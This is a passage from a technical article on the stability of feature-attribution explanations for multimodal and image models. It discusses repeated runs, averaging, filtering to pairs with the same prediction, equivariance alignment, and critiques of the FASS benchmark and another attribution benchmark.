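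These percentages may not hold for video and sound, where neighbouring units often contain the same information. Fu and colleagues included models that accept images but tested them only on text, and Shen and colleagues studied speech alone. Yan and colleagues used real video and audio, but they compared different unit lengths rather than repeated runs with the same settings. A direct measurement would apply the protocol to an audio-visual model and compare whole maps, with separate results for sampled responses, new masks and retrained copies.

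### Stable but far from the reference

Low variation can also come from an approximation that makes the same error every time. Hwang and colleagues tested K-means, which replaces the background data with a small number of representative points. Its explanations varied much less between runs than those from random sampling. They compared the explanations from both methods with ones that used the full training data as the background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from this reference in 89% of the K-means runs but only 6% of the random sampling runs.

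A different background defines a different Shapley value, so the K-means scores are not necessarily wrong. But an analyst who wants scores relative to the real population would do better with the less stable method. Someone who checked only the agreement between runs would choose K-means instead.

### When to average

Averaging helps when all runs estimate the same quantity and their errors are independent. If the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the average of $R$ runs has a standard deviation of

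$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{R}}.$$

Averaging five runs reduces the random error by a factor of about 2.2 if the runs use new masks or background samples but the same saved response and trained model. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all runs share, such as those caused by an unsuitable placeholder. It also doesn't reduce rounding error if each run uses the same routine on the same input, because the error is then identical every time.

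Averaging over retrained copies of a model can create an explanation that fits none of them. Suppose five of ten copies give the whistle a score of 0.6 and the steam 0, while the other five do the reverse. Each averages 0.3, which suggests that every copy used both. If a caption scores 0.35 in all ten copies, it ranks first in the average although it ranked second in every copy. Averaging over different responses can cause the same problem.

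Maps from different runs can fall into two groups even when the model has only one way of reaching its answer. If ContextCite credits one of two similar seconds with some masks and the other with different masks, the split comes from the explainer. Dividing the credit equally between the two seconds may then be more accurate than either run. It helps to know what produced the groups before deciding whether to combine them.

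Five runs can easily miss a less common pattern. If one run in ten produces a different kind of map, all five will look alike 59% of the time. When the runs split into groups, the analyst can show one map from each group and state how many runs produced it.

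## Stability when the input changes slightly

Besides repeating a run on the same input, an analyst can change the input in a way that should not matter. For the kitchen clip, that could mean compressing the soundtrack, shifting the frames by a few pixels, or rewording "What made her turn?" as "Why did she turn round?". The analyst then explains the answer again and compares the two maps, for example by their top-k overlap. (*Stability* has a different meaning in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), where an explanation is stable if adding a few features to the highlighted ones rarely changes the prediction.)

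### Keeping only pairs with the same answer

If the compressed clip makes the model answer "The phone", a good map should change, so that pair says nothing about the explanation's stability. The remedy is to keep only the inputs whose prediction survives the change:

$$D_\tau = \{x \in D : \arg\max f(x) = \arg\max f(\tau(x))\}.$$

Here $D$ is the set of inputs, $\tau$ is the alteration, and $\arg\max f(x)$ is the highest-scoring answer. The retention rate is the share of inputs that remain.

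Suppose the attribution maps for a clip and its altered version overlap by 0.8 on average when the model's answer stays the same and by 0.3 when it changes. For a model that keeps its answer on 40 of 100 altered clips, the average over all clips is 0.50. For a model that keeps it on 90, the average is 0.75. The second average is higher only because that model changes its answer less often, not because the explanation method is more stable on it. Averaging only the clips where the answer stays the same gives 0.8 for both models.

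This filter matters for multimodal models because harmless changes to the input often alter their answers. *PSF-Med* (2026) reworded questions to medical vision-language models and found that the share of changed answers varied 11-fold between models. Rewordings that framed the presence or absence of a finding differently caused the most changes, although the meaning stayed the same.

The filter ignores confidence, so a pair counts as unchanged even if the probability of "kettle" falls from 0.95 to 0.40, as long as it remains the top answer. The filter also selects the inputs on which the model is most robust, and these may differ between models. A fair comparison of two models should use only the inputs that the filter keeps for both.

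Free-text answers need a looser criterion than identical wording, because "The kettle" and "The kettle whistled" can give the same answer in different words. One option is to keep only the pairs of inputs whose answers mean the same thing, then compute the log-probability of the original response given each input and drop any pair where the two values differ by more than a fixed amount.

### An unchanged answer can hide changed evidence

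Even with a strict filter, the model may reach the same answer from different evidence. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) showed this without using any attribution method. Its model, trained to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive, had two parts. The first part selected about 20% of the words, and the second saw only those words, so the evidence behind each prediction was known. The test was to find synonym substitutions that kept the prediction but changed the selection as much as possible. With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the sentences had a variant whose selected words did not overlap with the original selection, even when synonyms counted as identical. With 20% replaced, 50.5% did.

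These are worst cases found by a deliberate search, so random noise would probably change the selection less often. But they show that a faithful map can change completely while the answer stays the same. With only two possible answers, a model that chose at random would also repeat its answer half the time.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore compare the change in an explanation with the change inside the model. If $e$ and $e'$ are the two explanations and $h$ and $h'$ the model's internal states, their relative representation stability is

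$$\max_{x'} \frac{\lVert (e-e')/e \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert (h-h')/h \rVert,\ \epsilon\big)},$$

where $x'$ runs over slightly altered inputs with the same predicted class, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Lower values are better. If the explanation changes by 50% and the input by 1%, the ratio of those two changes is 50. If the internal state changed by 40%, the ratio to that change is only 1.25, so the explanation's change looks much less excessive.

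A low ratio doesn't show that the explanation changed in the right way, because a method that returned a random new map whenever the internal state changed a lot could score well. Dividing by $e$ also gives a lot of weight to features whose original scores were close to zero.

The removal test for retrained copies of a model also works here, and more directly. The analyst hides each map's top-ranked seconds in both clips. If each set has the higher lift of the two in its own clip, the model probably relied on different seconds in each clip and the maps reflected the change.

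### Aligning the maps before comparing them

When an alteration moves the evidence, a faithful map should move with it. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, write this condition, called equivariance, as

$$A(t(x)) \approx t(A(x)),$$

where $A$ produces the map and $t$ is the transformation, such as a shift or rotation. The map of the shifted image should match the shifted map of the original image.

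Suppose a frame of the kitchen clip is divided into columns and the kettle is in column 3. Shifting the picture two columns to the right moves the kettle to column 5. One method highlights the kettle, and another highlights column 4 in every picture.

| | Original | Shifted | Overlap without alignment | Overlap with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the kettle | Column 3 | Column 5 | 0 | 1 |
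| Always the same | Column 4 | Column 4 | 1 | 0 |

Without alignment, the useless map gets a perfect score and the faithful one gets zero. The comparison should also leave out the strip that the shift pushes out of the frame and the blank strip it creates on the other side. Sound needs the same treatment, because adding two seconds of silence before the clip moves the whistle from second 12 to second 14.

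Alignment does not help with changes that move nothing in the input, such as noise or compression. Under these changes, a constant map gets a perfect stability score, and a very smooth map can score well because small changes average out. Comparing the score with how similar the method's maps are for unrelated inputs reveals both problems.

Paraphrases are harder to align because their words may not correspond one to one. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations for different texts with the same label, rather than matching each text to its paraphrase, and reports how their average similarity changes after paraphrasing. For the language model BERT on a test set of film-review sentences, the average similarity fell from 0.110 to 0.095. But two reviews can be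 positive for different reasons, so this score does not measure whether a text's explanation stays the same when that text is reworded.

Low stability can also come from the model. Jiao and colleagues trained an image classifier to use corresponding regions before and after a transformation, and its attribution stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27 while its accuracy fell by 0.28 percentage points. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) found that leading heatmap methods lost much of their equivariance when the model's predictions were only approximately invariant to the transformation.

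### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar built their benchmark, the Feature Attribution Stability Suite (FASS), around the same-prediction filter. FASS tests only image classifiers. They applied five changes to about 70,000 images: a 15° rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 1.5-fold increase in brightness, random noise, and strong JPEG compression. They explained four networks with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients. For the pairs that pass the filter, FASS reports its three similarity scores and their average.

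Agarwal and colleagues' formulas already required the predicted class to stay the same. FASS adds the retention rate for each condition. The table gives the range over the four networks, in percent.

| Dataset | Rotation | Shift | Brightness | Noise | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 36–68 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 70–73 | under 0.1 |
| COCO | 45–88 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 63–91 | under 0.1–12 |
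| CIFAR-10 | 21–45 | under 0.1–0.6 | under 0.1–9 | 12–29 | under 0.1 |

Only rotation and noise leave enough pairs for a reliable comparison. Under 0.1% of the 40,000 ImageNet photographs is fewer than 40 pairs, which conflicts with the paper's statement that every condition kept at least 553. The headline retention rate of 63.3% for ImageNet averages only rotation and noise, while the much lower figures for the other two datasets include all five changes. COCO's average for rotation and noise alone is 67%.

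The near-zero rates are hard to believe. ImageNet photographs are themselves JPEG files, and a classifier that changed its answer on 99.9% of recompressed photographs would be of little use. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the blank border after a shift, saturated pixels and compression artefacts make the images unfamiliar. But rotation also leaves blank areas, and many predictions stayed the same after it. The test procedure may also contain an error.

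For the COCO dataset, the benchmark replaced each network's final layer with a new one for COCO's 80 categories but did no fine-tuning on it, so the new layer was apparently untrained. The next table therefore leaves COCO out. It shows the average of the three stability scores over the four networks, calculated from Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's detailed results.

| Method | ImageNet: rotation | ImageNet: noise | CIFAR-10: rotation | CIFAR-10: noise |
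|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Grad-CAM has the best score in every column. On CIFAR-10, only Grad-CAM's explanations are disturbed more by rotation than by noise, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that rotation is more disruptive for all methods and datasets.

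Where rotation does score lower, misalignment may partly explain it. The formulas compare the two maps pixel by pixel without first rotating one back. A 15° rotation moves a point that is 80 pixels from the centre by about 21 pixels, so even a map that follows the object perfectly scores lower. The effect is smaller for Grad-CAM than for the finer maps, because each cell of its coarse grid is 32 pixels wide in most of these networks. Grad-CAM's lead under noise cannot come from misalignment, but it may come from smoothness.

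The benchmark computes all its stability scores from filtered pairs, so it doesn't show how much the scores would change without the filter. It reports how many comparisons the filter removes, up to 99.9% in some conditions.

### Stability within and across modalities

A multimodal explanation can change in the modality that someone altered or in one that nobody touched. Agarwal gives a condition for each case. Let $\mathcal{E}_m(x)$ be the explanation for modality $m$, and let $x'$ be the input after a small change to modality $m$ that preserves its meaning. Stability within a modality requires

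$$\lVert \mathcal{E}_m(x') - \mathcal{E}_m(x) \rVert \le L'_m\, \lVert x'_m - x_m \rVert,$$

and stability across modalities requires, for every other modality $n$,

$$\lVert \mathcal{E}_n(x') - \mathcal{E}_n(x) \rVert \le L_{n,m}\, \lVert x'_m - x_m \rVert.$$

The constants $L'_m$ and $L_{n,m}$ limit how much the explanation may change for a given change in the input.

Suppose the model diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and a doctor's notes, and the words "cough", "fever" and "smoker" in the notes have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Someone brightens the X-ray slightly, the diagnosis stays the same, and the scores become 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The text explanation has changed by a distance of 0.28, although the text is unchanged. If the change to the image has size 0.1, the second condition holds only if $L_{n,m}$ is at least 2.8.

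Whether 2.8 is too high depends on the units and on the limit the analyst chooses. A paraphrase has no natural measure of size, so for text it is simpler to report the overlap between the explanations before and after rewording. Rewording the question about the kitchen clip is a convenient cross-modal test because the 40 scored units of sound and video stay the same and need no alignment.

In Agarwal's example, a slight change to a photograph of a white dog beside a bicycle left the model's caption the same but reordered the concepts in the explanation, so that "memes" ranked above "puppy" and "labrador". This is a single case, and it illustrates instability within a modality more than across modalities because those concepts describe the altered image.

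When one modality changes slightly, a shift in attribution towards another can be correct. Mild noise on a soundtrack, for example, can make a model rely more on the video frames. *Which Modality Decides* (2026) gradually corrupted either the image or the text given to Gemma-3-4B, and attribution shifted towards the intact modality. At full corruption, this shift follows from how the method computes its scores, and the paper presents the result as evidence of sensitivity, not faithfulness.

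The two-player Shapley values can help detect such a shift. In the kitchen clip, they were 1.2 for the frames and 1.4 for the sound. If they become 1.7 and 0.8 after noise is added, the model now relies more on the frames, and the map should change too. If they hardly change, a large change in the map is more suspicious, although the model could still have switched to different evidence within one modality.

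Shares of attention mass add up to 1 across all modalities, so a change to the frames that lowers their share can raise the sound's share, even if the relative weights of the seconds of sound stay the same. Rescaling the scores within each modality before comparing them removes this effect.

### Eleven methods on three architectures

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 attribution methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. They used ResNet-50, a convolutional network; ViT-Base, a transformer; and CLIP without its text encoder, so this benchmark also tests only image models. They ranked the methods on six metrics of faithfulness, localization and robustness and averaged the ranks. Their robustness metric, sensitivity, is the largest change in the map that a small change $\delta$ to the image can cause:

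$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le r} \lVert A(x+\delta) - A(x) \rVert.$$

Lower values are better. The table shows four of the methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Overall rank: ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP | Sensitivity on ImageNet: ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 11 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
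| Occlusion | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients + SmoothGrad | 9 | 6 | 9 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

A different method ranks first on each architecture, so a method's good result on one is a poor predictor of its result on another. The exact ranks are less certain because two of the six metrics have identical values for every method in the ImageNet results, so the average effectively counts one result twice. The rankings for CLIP on ImageNet are also inconsistent, with SmoothGrad first in the main table but a variant of integrated gradients ahead of it in the detailed results.

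Some of the sensitivity figures are also hard to interpret. Kowsar and colleagues attribute occlusion's sensitivity of zero on ResNet-50 to its fixed sliding window, but the same window gives 0.47 on ViT-Base, and a deterministic method can still respond to a changed image. SmoothGrad draws new noise for each map unless the seed is fixed, so part of its high sensitivity may come from the noise rather than the change to the image. The metric also doesn't exclude images whose predicted class changes, since images had to be classified correctly only before the change.

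SmoothGrad was the least stable method on ImageNet for all three architectures, yet Agarwal and colleagues had found it the most stable on average for tables of personal data. Results for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and ImageNet also differ, as it was the most stable method in FASS but the second least stable here. One likely reason is that FASS is higher when explanations have similar structure and order, while sensitivity measures the distance between them, which can be large even when the order of the scores stays the same.
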